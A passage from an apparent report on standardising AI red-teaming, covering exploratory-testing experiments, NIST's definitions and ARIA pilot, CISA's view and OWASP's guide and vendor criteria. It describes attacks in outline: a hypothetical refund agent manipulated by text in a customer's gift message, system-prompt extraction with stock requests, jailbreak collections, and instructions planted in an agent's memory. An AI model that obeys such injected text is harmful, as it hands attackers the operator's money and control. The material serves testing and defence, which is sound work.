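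It is much harder to tell whether the fears came true. People who wanted to continue the project called the standard "widely used" but gave no figures. The company blog Razor reported that eBay had formally rejected it, but that is only one firm. No published study seems to have measured whether 29119 displaced exploratory testing or improved anybody's testing. If most companies ignored it, or bought it and carried on as before, it would have done little harm or good.

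### Exploratory and scripted testing in experiments

The evidence is better on the narrower question of whether testers find more defects when they write their test cases down first. Three controlled experiments compared testing with and without prewritten test cases, though none tested 29119 itself. All three used jEdit, an open-source text editor in which the researchers had planted extra defects.

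Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2007) had 79 master's students each test one set of features with scripts and another without, in 90-minute sessions. Writing the scripts beforehand took the students seven hours on average. They found slightly more defects when exploring, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. With scripts they filed twice as many false reports, meaning duplicates, reports of defects that didn't exist, and reports nobody could understand.

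Many of those students complained that they had run out of time, so Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students and no time limit. Scripted testing did slightly better, but the difference could again be due to chance. Scripted testing took 19.5 hours per student, including 14 hours to design the tests, while exploratory testing took 4.6 hours.

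*An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) compared exploratory and scripted testing with 24 practitioners from three companies and 46 students. Each person used one approach and had 90 minutes, including time to write any test cases. The exploratory testers found 292 defects and the scripted testers found 64 (62 in some of the paper's tables). Thirty of the defects found by exploratory testers appeared only when three or more conditions coincided, compared with two of those found by scripted testers.

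| Experiment | Testers | Time | Defects per person, exploratory / scripted | False reports per person, exploratory / scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itkonen and colleagues | 79 students | 90 minutes per session, scripts written earlier | 7.04 / 6.37 | About twice as many when scripted |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 51 students | No limit | 5.47 / 6.06 | 1.84 / 2.90 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 24 practitioners, 46 students | 90 minutes, including writing the scripts | 8.34 / 1.83 | 0.77 / 1.26 |

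The scripted group in the third experiment had to write its cases and run them within the same hour and a half, which explains the large gap. The result shows that scripting is at a disadvantage when time is short, but not that finished scripts work badly. The first two experiments suggest that they work about as well as exploring. The difference in false reports was not statistically significant there either, and the paper's subgroup figures for the explorers add up to 44 false reports where the total is 27, so the comparison of false reports is weak evidence.

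The two student experiments give solid evidence of extra false reports, which is curious because the students were following their own scripts. Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that a tester with a script compares the screen with the expected result and reports each mismatch without considering whether several have the same cause.

Scripts had advantages that defect counts do not measure. The students in both experiments felt scripts gave them better coverage and more guidance. When exploring, some felt lost, and many found that keeping a log interrupted their work. In the experiment without a time limit, students who spent longer running scripts tended to find more defects, while longer exploration brought almost no gain. Itkonen and Mäntylä also accept that large organisations may want scripts for accountability, contracts or repeating tests after a change.

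### What students and a text editor can show

Students are adequate subjects for some of this research. In the first two experiments each student used both approaches, so differences in talent and motivation largely cancelled out, and all had learned the same design techniques. The results probably hold for beginners in industry. Only 21% of the students in the first experiment and 43% in the second had worked as testers.

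The experiments reveal much less about experts. In the third, practitioners found somewhat more defects than students, but the difference was not significant. This may be because the program was a text editor, and most people know how one should behave. Testing a hospital's dosing software takes knowledge that students lack, and exploratory testers have no script to supply it. Still, they don't always need to be professionals. Itkonen and Mäntylä describe a project in which 14 testers, mostly ordinary users with two days' training, reported about 150 defects in a web publishing system in two days. Fixing the worst 65 delayed the system's launch by three months.

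jEdit is a real program of more than 80,000 lines, but the testers saw only a few of its features, and the researchers had made sure there was plenty to find. In the second experiment, the features contained 48 known defects, half of them planted. Nothing in these results tells a team how to look for the one dangerous fault in a mature product. The students also ran scripts that they had written themselves, while companies often have an experienced tester write a script for a cheaper one to follow.

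Bolton, who sided with the exploratory testers, criticised the 2007 experiment in DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*. He objected that people treat exploratory testing as a technique when it is an approach, within which a tester can use any technique. This objection is somewhat weaker because the researchers taught everyone the same techniques, such as trying values at the edge of an allowed range. They compared designing tests before the session with designing them during it.

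Who does the testing may matter more than the technique they use. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite Juristo and colleagues' 2004 review of testing experiments, which found that combining several testers revealed more faults than combining several techniques.

### Session-based test management

In 2000 Jonathan Bach, James Bach's brother, published session-based test management, a way of managing exploration that deals with the complaints about logging and getting lost. Afzal and colleagues used it for their exploratory group and describe how it works.

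A session starts with a charter, a short statement of what to investigate and why. The charter in the experiment listed the features to cover in order of priority and set the goal of revealing as many defects as possible. It suggested trying invalid inputs and unusual combinations, and included questions to keep in mind, such as whether a function did anything it shouldn't. It contained no test cases. For the shoe shop's refund agent, a charter might read: "Find out whether text that customers type into an order can change what the agent does about refunds."

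The session has a time limit, often 90 minutes, though Bach did not require that length. During the session, the tester may follow any lead that serves the charter. The limit lets a manager plan work by the session and stops a tester from spending days on one interesting lead.

While working, the tester notes what she tried, what happened and what she would like to try next, and these notes become a session report. They needn't be elaborate, but exploratory testers do document their work. In the experiment, they each produced about 40 lines of text and screenshots, compared with 50 for the scripted group.

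The test lead then debriefs the tester by going through the report with them, giving feedback, and either accepting the report or asking for more. At the shoe shop, the tester would mention in the debriefing that the agent had repeated a customer's gift message. A good lead would ask which other fields the agent reads and write the next charter about those. Accepted reports go into a store, and a program scans them for the time spent on each activity and the number of sessions completed.

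A standard could require a charter, notes, a report and a debriefing for each session without requiring anyone to decide the tests in advance. An assessor can check that the charter existed before the session, that the notes and report exist, and that somebody held the debriefing. These checks don't show whether the debriefing was any good. A lead who knows little about the system will accept a thin report, and the number of completed sessions measures only effort.

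The evidence that the method works comes from people who used and liked it. Itkonen and Mäntylä summarise two such reports from 2003. In one, managers could see and control the testing better, and developers came to trust the testers more. In the other, Wood and James, who worked on medical software, complained that "housekeeping" documents took time away from testing. They proposed adding sessions to the standard methods rather than replacing them, which suggests that sessions can coexist with fairly heavy formal demands.

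### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Much of the 2014 dispute could happen again. If red-teamers never join a national committee, others will define their work. Defining exploration as spontaneous would do the same damage in the new document as in the old one, and customers who can't judge a red team will again ask for a certificate.

The experiments apply less well to AI red-teaming, mainly because AI systems vary in their answers. A defect in a text editor usually comes back when the tester repeats the same steps, and the researchers counted a report as false if they could not reproduce it. Under that rule, they would probably reject a real finding if the attack worked only once in fifty tries. Scripted tests are also less reliable, since the same script can pass one day and fail the next on an unchanged system. Red-teamers therefore need more exact notes than most exploratory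 testers keep.

The jEdit testers also had a user's guide as their test oracle, which a red team looking for harmful advice lacks. A debriefing is a natural place to argue over a doubtful answer. If the team still disagrees afterwards, the report should record that.

Exploratory testing looked efficient in 2013 largely because a student needed 14 hours to design test cases by hand. Automated attacks reduce that work, which removes much of the efficiency argument against preparing tests in advance, but they may not find what a person would have found.

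The 2014 critics' case against paperwork is also weaker for AI, because a bank or regulator relying on a developer's red team usually can't repeat the exercise and has only the report to judge it by. The customer who ignored her test plan could open the software and see whether it worked. One of Bach's readers jokingly asked when ISO would publish a standard for writing novels. The joke is fair as a defence of creative work, but a company deciding whether to let an AI system handle refunds needs to know how it was tested, while a reader doesn't need to know how a novel was written.

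## NIST's definitions and its draft testing standard

In October 2023, about a year and a half before work began on the ISO/IEC specification, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, dedicated red teams usually do this testing with adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. They look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and risks from misuse.

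This definition excludes very little. "Often" and "usually" describe common practice, so work done without the developer's help still counts as red-teaming. "Structured" might be a condition, but the order doesn't define it. Under the definition, red-teaming is also a kind of testing that is meant to find behaviour nobody foresaw, and NIST's later work on the word "testing" makes those two ideas hard to reconcile.

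### What the order asked for and what survived

The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines that would enable developers, especially those of the most capable general-purpose models, to conduct red-team tests. Companies building such models had to report their red-team results to the government, and NIST's guidance was to become the basis for those tests. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes a larger promise of "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked NIST to start by defining and distinguishing the types of AI red-teaming in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024).

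By the July 2024 deadline, NIST had no step-by-step guide to red-teaming. It reported its progress on this task and two related ones in a single list, which included a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models, a free software tool called Dioptra for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system, and a new evaluation programme called ARIA.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the companies' duty to report under it and the definition's official standing. NIST's guidance remained available because it had always been voluntary. A second draft of the misuse guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out the same month and still quotes the order's instruction in its notes.

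### Four kinds of red team

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is a companion to its general risk framework and advises on who should be in a red team. It lists twelve risks of generative AI, from help with chemical weapons to invented facts, and describes four kinds of red team in an appendix.

One kind of red team consists of members of the public who might use the system, drawing on their own experience. They need no technical background, and NIST thinks such exercises can work better with large groups. Another kind consists of specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. When specialists are scarce, an organisation can combine the two, for example by having specialists check or rewrite prompts written by the public. People can also work with a generative AI system that produces attacks, which may cost less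 than using people alone. NIST adds that people and AI systems may be suited to drawing out different harms.

Including the general public departs from the executive order's description of dedicated red teams. It also conflicts with usage in computer security, where few people would call several hundred untrained volunteers a red team.

NIST links the quality of the results to the team's background and expertise. It recommends a team that is diverse in demographics and disciplines, knows the subject, and understands the social and cultural setting in which people will use the system. This advice is sensible but hard to assess, because NIST doesn't say how much diversity or expertise is enough. If a hospital recruited two nurses and a pharmacist to attack a chatbot for patients, an assessor couldn't tell whether the team met the recommendation. The Profile also advises organisations to analyse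 red-team results further before basing decisions on them, which is easier to check because the analysis leaves a record.

### The ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes NIST's ARIA pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST examined the applications at three levels. Model testing used prompts that NIST fixed in advance. In red-teaming, people tried to break an application's guardrails, the rules on what it may and may not reveal. Field testers used the applications as ordinary customers would.

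The applications did one or more of three jobs: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around a user's diet, and planning trips. Each job included a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. A plot twist stood for private or dangerous information, a forbidden ingredient for harms from personalisation such as bias, and an imaginary landmark for any confident falsehood in a model's output. This let NIST involve the public without asking anyone to extract instructions for a weapon. But developers train models to withhold dangerous information and mostly don't train them to withhold spoilers, so results from the spoiler tests may not predict how well a model withholds instructions for a weapon.

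NIST (2025) defined a guardrail failure as the application releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content, so a developer couldn't get a perfect result by making the application refuse everything. The red-teamers' instructions described both kinds of failure and gave examples, such as getting the travel planner to offer a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards, the red-teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort this took, and whether they had changed strategy.

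Even with these simple rules, people often couldn't tell whether a guardrail had failed. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot, and four of them assessed risk. In 964 risk assessments, they recorded a violation 185 times and no violation 445 times. In 223 others, an earlier answer had made the question irrelevant. They were undecided in the remaining 111, which is 15% of the assessments where the question applied. After calibration, NIST reports 49 violations and 218 non-violations. None of these figures is an attack success rate, because they mix ordinary use with attacks and one dialogue could receive several assessments.

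NIST combined the labels and questionnaire answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. It published three examples.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each had a different task. Within each row, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels. Red-teaming determined the overall score only for the trip planner. The meal planner did worst on a script of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. In the script, the user mentions a nut allergy, asks for a version for someone with coeliac disease, and finally asks why there is no cheese.

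In these examples, the red-teaming score is the average of the annotators' labels and the red-teamers' own answers, including whether the application's output seemed relevant. The score therefore measures more than how easily people broke the guardrails, so it doesn't show that eight prompts about hamburgers outperformed a red team.

The questionnaire also asked whether the red-teamers had produced harmful results outside the scenario, but the answers do not enter the example scores. Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media, in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that red-teaming and field testing can reveal effects "not known ahead of time". An evaluator can collect unexpected findings quite easily, but deciding in advance how many points they are worth is much harder.

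ARIA's lead told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that the programme is for research, not oversight or certification. It has still led to guidance that other organisations can follow. NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026, according to its *Search Publications by* listing for one of the manual's authors.

### A public red team and an unpublished report

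Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, recruited members of the public for ARIA's red-teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone aged 18 or over living in the United States could enrol, and that 457 people did. In September and October 2024 they attacked three language models online in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players score by reaching set goals.

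The contest was also a qualifier for an exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security held in Arlington, Virginia, that October. Humane Intelligence chose the red team from the 30 highest scorers and divided it into two groups. They attacked office software that four companies or other owners had submitted, including a tool that turned text into video and one that answered questions about documents. Selecting people by their results is more informative than counting their years of experience. But skill at getting a chatbot to reveal spoilers may not carry over to a document system, where an attacker could hide instructions in a file.

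The CAMLIS organisers took six risk categories from NIST's Profile, about half of its list, and told the teams to make the software produce outputs that fell under them. They then asked the teams how useful the categories had been for red-teaming. This works well for finding out whether a category makes sense to the people who have to use it, but less well for finding out what the list leaves out, because the teams spent their time on the risks it named.

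Kennedy and colleagues give no figures for the results. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers worked for two days and found 139 new ways to break the systems. A reader can't tell whether 139 is a lot without knowing how many attempts they made or how they counted similar attacks. Wired, which broke the story in August 2025, reported that participants considered some of NIST's categories too poorly defined to be useful. That would be the most valuable finding for anyone drafting a standard, because a team can't report whether it covered a category it doesn't understand.

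The full report never came out, so outsiders can't check the finding, and NIST lost the chance to show publicly how well its own categories worked. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report was never published, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the fact that "it was January 2025". The Decoder also describes the reasons as reportedly political.

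Kennedy and colleagues also describe a third exercise, in which Singapore's media regulator and Humane Intelligence looked for bias in nine countries and languages. The results helped build new benchmarks. From all three exercises, Kennedy and colleagues conclude that governments almost anywhere could run large-scale public red-teaming. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, which organised the exercises, and their short paper doesn't compare a public team with an expert one on the same system. The exercises show that a government can recruit a public team, but not whether that team finds what experts would miss.

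### What NIST means by testing

In March 2025 NIST began a project to write "zero drafts", detailed proposals that it gives to a standards body to develop further. One of the project's two topics is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), NIST's name for ways of checking an AI system. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes how the TEVV draft would define its terms.

Evaluation, the broadest of these terms, means using a documented method to determine, by measurement or judgement, whether and how far something meets documented criteria. Verification is evaluation against a specification, such as one a client gave to a developer. Validation means determining whether the product meets the needs of its intended use. Testing is one of many evaluation methods, and NIST defines it as the "strictly specified determination" of measurable characteristics by a repeatable procedure. One of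 NIST's examples is scoring a system on how many inputs from a given dataset it answers correctly.

The shoe shop tester wasn't testing in this sense when she discovered that a gift message could trigger a refund. She had no procedure that specified gift messages, and another person following her plan might never have thought of them. She was testing when she repeated the successful attack and counted the refunds, because she then had a measurable characteristic and a procedure that somebody else could follow.

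Her discovery could still count as evaluation if the shop had written down that the agent must not pay undue refunds and the team had documented its methods. A charter and session notes like those exploratory testers use might be enough. Harms that nobody listed beforehand are harder to fit, since evaluation, too, requires criteria. NIST leaves some room for them by accepting that evaluators can work with concepts they haven't fully turned into measurements, such as user satisfaction.

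In the same document, NIST observes that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with other uses in AI and in other fields. It promises to avoid such inconsistencies but doesn't specify which uses are wrong. NIST's own publications also use the term in different ways. The ARIA report, which came out after the outline, calls red-teaming a "testing level", although its red-teamers improvised and a repeat would have produced different dialogues. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term for contests to invent new attacks.

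NIST also declines to recommend particular methods, because it thinks the field is changing too fast to standardise them. It plans to catalogue methods in an appendix, with fields for each one's inputs, outputs, strengths and weaknesses. So far the appendix has only the fields, with no entries, so it doesn't show where red-teaming belongs. NIST's caution is reasonable given how quickly red-teaming has changed, but a company could follow the future standard closely and still not know how to run a red team.

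Although the outline lacks the catalogue, its general advice is useful to red teams. NIST wants reports to explain what the evaluators could and could not measure, why they prioritized one objective over another, and how long the results are likely to remain valid. It warns against judging a system's security from the model alone. It also describes a trade-off that applies to scoring a red team's findings, which is that simplifying a concept tends to make results more consistent but may make them less informative about what the evaluators wanted to know. For instance, two assessors will agree more readily on whether a chatbot used a word from a banned list than on whether it humiliated someone.

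### Two vocabularies and one certificate

NIST's outline bases its definition of testing on the ISO 17000 family of standards, which covers conformity assessment, or checking whether something meets a standard. Those standards define testing as determining characteristics of an object according to a procedure. NIST narrowed this definition by requiring the procedure to be repeatable and the determination to be strictly specified. NIST's definition seems to clash with the title of ISO/IEC's "Testing of AI" series, which includes a draft specification on red-teaming.

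The AI-testing series follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, whose first part defines testing as activities that help people discover or evaluate properties of the thing under test. This definition includes discovery, so it covers exploratory red-teaming. The two vocabularies serve different kinds of work. A laboratory that certifies helmets needs another laboratory to get the same result, whereas a software team wants to find the faults in its program before customers do.

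The difference matters when a contract or certificate depends on the word "test". A bank might require the supplier of a chatbot to "test the system for harmful behaviour". Under NIST's definition, the supplier could run 500 fixed prompts and report the score without ever hiring a red team. Under the 29119 definition, it could hold a few exploratory sessions whose results nobody can reproduce. In both cases the supplier could honestly claim to have met the requirement, but the bank would learn quite different things about the chatbot.

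A supplier might also claim that its red-teaming followed a standard, or that the chatbot itself meets a standard for resisting misuse. A red team's plans, logs and reports are good evidence for the first claim but weak evidence for the second, and customers will easily confuse the two claims.

None of this excludes red-teaming from certification. In NIST's outline, evaluation includes more than testing, and one example is assessors checking an AI system against a standard. The ISO 17000 vocabulary also includes inspection, in which an inspector may use professional judgement to decide whether something meets general requirements. A red team's exploratory work looks more like inspection than a laboratory test. A contract could ask separately for exploratory attacks and for repeated trials of each attack that works, so that the bank would know which findings another team could reproduce.

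### CISA's case for ordinary software testing

Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), saw much less need for a new vocabulary. They argued in *AI Red Teaming* that AI systems are software, so AI red-teaming belongs within AI TEVV, which belongs within the TEVV that software engineers have practised for more than forty years. They accepted that AI needs some different tools, but objected to organisations setting up a parallel process to achieve much the same end.

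They answer three arguments for treating AI separately. The first is that AI poses unusual safety risks. They reply with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on operations happening in the wrong order. The second argument is that AI especially needs checks on how it handles unfamiliar situations. They point to automatic brakes, which must cope with slippery roads and pedestrians who step out unexpectedly. The third is that only AI behaves unpredictably. They cite a flaw in NGINX, a widely used web server, where changing a byte or so of input could give an attacker control of the machine.

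The Therac-25 is good evidence that intermittent failures predate language models. The argument about unpredictability is weaker. Spring and Bawa call all software "fundamentally probabilistic" and cite Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. The theorem limits what anyone can prove about a program in advance, but it doesn't make the program random. A chatbot often gives different answers to the same question, while an ordinary calculator app doesn't, even though the theorem applies to both.

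Their examples also have a clear test oracle. Everyone agrees that a radiotherapy machine must not give a patient a massive overdose and that a stranger must not take over a web server. ARIA's annotators sometimes contradicted their own judgments about what counted as a spoiler or a bad meal plan, and forty years of experience in software testing won't resolve that. NIST also notes in its outline that engineers usually test complex software by checking its parts and then how they fit together, but that this often works badly for AI because nobody can predict how a model will affect the components around it.

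CISA's position on management, however, is sound. A company that already has people who authorise attacks, track flaws and check repairs should use them for AI too. At the shoe shop, this would ensure that if the AI team knows the agent pays undue refunds, the staff responsible for the payment service know too.

Spring and Bawa's definition of red-teaming is harder to accept. They describe it as third-party evaluation, which would exclude the in-house teams that do much of the red-teaming at AI companies. Under the executive order, red teams would often work with developers and did not have to come from outside. A standard that adopted CISA's definition would change who may claim to have red-teamed a model, so its drafters would need to make that choice openly.

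### Comments on the outline and the route to ISO/IEC

NIST invited comments on the outline until 12 September 2025, and the industry groups responded favorably. TechNet (2025), a trade association whose members include many leading AI developers, welcomed the chance to contribute to a high-level standard. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, praised the zero-draft process as a way to reach voluntary standards grounded in industry expertise. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which large AI developers support, agreed that rigorous TEVV is essential for trust in AI. Companies had little to oppose because the framework is voluntary and prescribes no methods.

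Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public AI models, raised a more basic objection. It argued that evaluating AI is "not limited to TEVV" and also includes methods such as benchmarking, studies of real-world impact and exploratory testing. The disagreement is partly over labels, since NIST's definition of "evaluation" is broad enough to cover most of these. But "exploratory testing" would be close to a contradiction under NIST's definition, although software testers have used the term for decades. NIST will have to address this conflict if it wants its terms to agree with those of other fields, as it promised.

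Once NIST finishes its draft, it will submit it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. INCITS/AI may then propose the draft as a new international project, and the subcommittee's members would vote on whether to take it up. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor to a national body, so the text, including its definition of testing, could change considerably.

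Progress has been slow. As of 30 July 2026, NIST had published only the outline of its TEVV zero draft and had just released its other zero draft, on documenting AI models and datasets, for comment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the documentation draft as the first document from the pilot.

The TEVV draft now has a task group in the NIST AI Consortium, formerly the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST renamed in May 2026 and refocused on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. Only organisations can join, so a self-employed red-teamer can't become a member. Each member must sign a research agreement that limits what it may say publicly about the consortium. Anyone may still email comments on the draft, but this gives them less influence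 than sitting in the group that writes the text.

NIST has reopened the question of definitions in a separate draft from August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which offers organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. NIST asked for comments until 6 October on several matters, the first of which was how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

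ETRI hopes to finish the red-teaming specification in December 2027. If the ISO/IEC subcommittee accepted a TEVV project during 2027, the usual three-year limit would let the work run into 2030. Red-teaming would probably have appeared under the heading "Testing of AI" well before an international standard could use NIST's narrower meaning. Supporters of that meaning would then have to persuade the subcommittee to contradict its own series.

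## OWASP's guide, checklists and criteria for choosing a red team

Companies that need to test a chatbot before ISO/IEC and NIST finish their work can download a free guide from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit whose volunteers write guidance on software security. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) came out on 23 January, about two months before work began on the ISO/IEC specification. OWASP has since added criteria for choosing a red-teaming provider, as well as a manual.

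### How a volunteer document becomes a working standard

The guide grew out of a June 2024 proposal, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, in which Sankar and Dunn (2024) called the red-teaming of generative AI "still a black art" and wanted to give it a "canonical methodology". They revised the proposal twice within a week as comments came in, and invited others to join. Twenty-seven contributors and four reviewers finished the guide less than eight months later.

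At ISO/IEC, national bodies nominate experts and vote on the text. When OWASP (2025) announced the guide, it invited anyone to join the working group's Slack channel and point out what was missing. This is much faster, and independent testers can take part without travelling to meetings. However, a list of contributors shows only who helped write the guide, without the record of national approval that an ISO/IEC ballot provides.

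The guide is also free. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy it, adapt it and use it commercially if they credit OWASP and share their version on the same terms. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 was neither free nor shareable when testers argued over it in 2014.

OWASP can't oblige anyone to follow its documents, but companies may use them to meet other obligations. For example, OWASP mentions Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, which requires start-ups to red-team for copyright problems, abusive content and other harms. Such a start-up needs a method it can show to others, and a free document from a well-known security foundation is a natural choice even if no contract names it. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) makes the choice easier by linking 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and frameworks from NIST and ISO. A compliance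 officer can use OWASP's lists to organise work that a law or a customer requires.

### Security, safety and trust

OWASP defines generative-AI red-teaming as a structured methodology in which people, automation and AI tools look for gaps in safety, security, trust and performance. Sankar and Dunn had described it in their proposal as the work of human testers, and the definition expanded to include automation within eight months.

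Security protects the operator, safety protects the users, and trust is about whether users and partners can rely on the system. In the shoe shop, an undue refund is a security problem because the shop loses money, abusing a customer is a safety problem, and inventing a deadline for returns is a trust problem because customers can't rely on the agent's answers. The invented deadline counts as a problem even if nobody attacked the agent, because OWASP broadens the idea of an adversary to include the model itself and its output.

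Taken literally, the word "performance" extends the definition to an agent that is merely bad at its job, which makes red-teaming even more of the "catch-all" that Google complained about. The short definition at the front of the guide leaves performance out, so a supplier and a customer could both quote OWASP and mean different things. OWASP's remedy is for everyone involved to agree on scope and objectives beforehand, which works for a single exercise but won't help someone who compares two reports later.

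For questions of scope, OWASP refers readers to three NIST documents, which it calls the "ultimate references". It also quotes NIST's vague advice on the diversity and expertise of a red team. OWASP adds seven competencies, from adversarial machine learning to social science and technical writing, but doesn't specify a level for any of them. These competencies are advisory, unlike the legally binding qualifications that some testers must meet.

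### Four phases and more than 200 tasks

OWASP divides an evaluation into four phases, each with a different target.

| Phase | What the team examines | An example at the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model by itself: bias, toxic output, built-in refusals, where it came from | Ask the bare model to approve a refund for someone who admits to lying |
| Implementation | Guardrails, filters and the documents the model consults | Plant a false returns policy among those documents |
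| System | Other components, the supply chain and how the model interacts with them | Send a €900 refund request straight to the payment service |
| Runtime | People and other AI systems working with it in operation | See whether staff approve whatever the agent recommends |

OWASP covered both the model and the system from the start, whereas the ISO/IEC drafters had not decided by June 2026 which to target. OWASP's guide also says that a team that finds a weakness in the bare model should check whether the same attack works in the finished product or whether the product's defences stop it. The runtime phase goes furthest beyond ordinary security testing because the weak point can be a person, such as a tired employee who clicks "approve".

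Each phase has a checklist, and together the checklists contain more than 200 tasks. The model phase has 68, some of which require much less skill than others.

| Item in the model checklist | Enough to tick it | What a useful attempt takes |
|---|---|---|
| "Evaluating model version detection" | Ask the chatbot which model it is | Comparing its answers with the habits of known models |
| "Testing system prompt recovery" | Paste a few stock requests for the chatbot's hidden instructions | Noticing when the chatbot has made its instructions up |
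| "Testing demographic bias patterns" | Run a public set of prompts with the names changed | Knowing which differences would hurt this product's users |
| "Testing ethical boundary conditions" | Ask about a few controversial subjects | Deciding where the boundary should be |
| "Evaluating unknown vulnerabilities" | Nothing in particular | Most of what makes someone a good red-teamer |

A beginner could do the first of these reasonably well in an afternoon. The last is the reason for hiring a red team, but it gets one line and the same weight as the others. The implementation checklist also includes "thermal/mechanical prompt attacks" without explaining what they are, so someone who doesn't know could tick the box without being able to test for them.

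OWASP's advice on techniques is more helpful. It recommends repeating each prompt because one that doesn't work at first may work later. Its example is 15 attempts, which is too few to find rare failures reliably. OWASP also warns that a model that passes most of an automated tool's tests may fail others, and that a model that fails may have been given tests designed for a different kind of model. It adds that a person still has to check whether the tool labelled the answers correctly.

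The guide's best example of red-teaming skill is an anecdote about a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot. A red team asked it in Japanese and in English about the legal blood alcohol limit. In English, it answered with the law of English-speaking places, which would have misled an English-speaking driver in Japan. A checklist can include testing in several languages, but the testers had to think of asking a car company's chatbot about drink-driving.

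### The signs of a good provider

On 4 February 2026, OWASP (2026) published its Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling, partly to help buyers recognise "jailbreak-only" offers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and anyone can download collections of them. In a jailbreak-only offer, the seller runs such a collection against a customer's chatbot, puts the results in a polished report and calls the work red-teaming.

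OWASP's criteria list signs of good and bad providers, as described in Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026). A good provider can reproduce attacks that take several turns of conversation, designs tests for the customer's own system, and finds problems that were not already known. It has people verify its most serious findings, and its reports connect each technical failure to the harm it would do the business. The bad signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that cover only what a model writes and not what it does through its tools.

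OWASP separates simple systems, such as chatbots and assistants that search company documents, from advanced ones, such as agents that call tools or work with other agents. For a simple system, the red-teaming provider should be able to adopt different personas, keep up pressure over a long conversation and attack through the documents the system retrieves. For an advanced system, the provider should also test whether an ordinary user's agent can be manipulated into using an administrator's tools, and whether an attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory to take effect later.

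According to *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), a review by the German security-testing firm usd, providers should demonstrate their competence by stating their methods and backing them up with concrete examples. Those that offer to test complex agents should be able to explain how attacks across several tools arise and how they would test for them, which is hard to do well without experience.

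As evidence, the criteria call for logs of the attempts and figures a buyer can interpret, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeeded or how often an agent made an unsafe tool call. The logs should let a customer replay a multi-step attack. Under the criteria, a score is suspect if the provider won't explain how it calculated the severity or how someone else could reproduce the result.

### Whether a buyer could apply the criteria

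Buyers can apply some of the criteria without expertise. A purchasing manager can ask how long the provider keeps the company's data and whether it shares any of it with the developer of an outside model. According to Help Net Security, buyers should expect specific answers. A serious provider should also be able to test destructive actions in a sandbox, where they do no real damage.

Novelty is much harder to judge. A buyer who has never seen the common jailbreaks can't tell a stock prompt from an original one, yet needs the criteria most. Running a free tool first would be a sensible precaution. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares ten open-source tools and six commercial ones. If a provider's trial report contains nothing that the free tool didn't find, the buyer should question whether the provider is worth the fee. A buyer with technical staff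 could also plant a flaw in a test copy of its system, as the researchers did with jEdit, to see which competing providers find it.

Insisting on reproducibility can also lead a buyer to dismiss a real flaw. Suppose a provider's gift-message attack on the shoe shop worked four times in twenty. If the true rate is 20%, three live attempts in a row have about an even chance of all failing. The shop should therefore ask for the number of successes and tries instead of insisting on seeing the attack work on demand.

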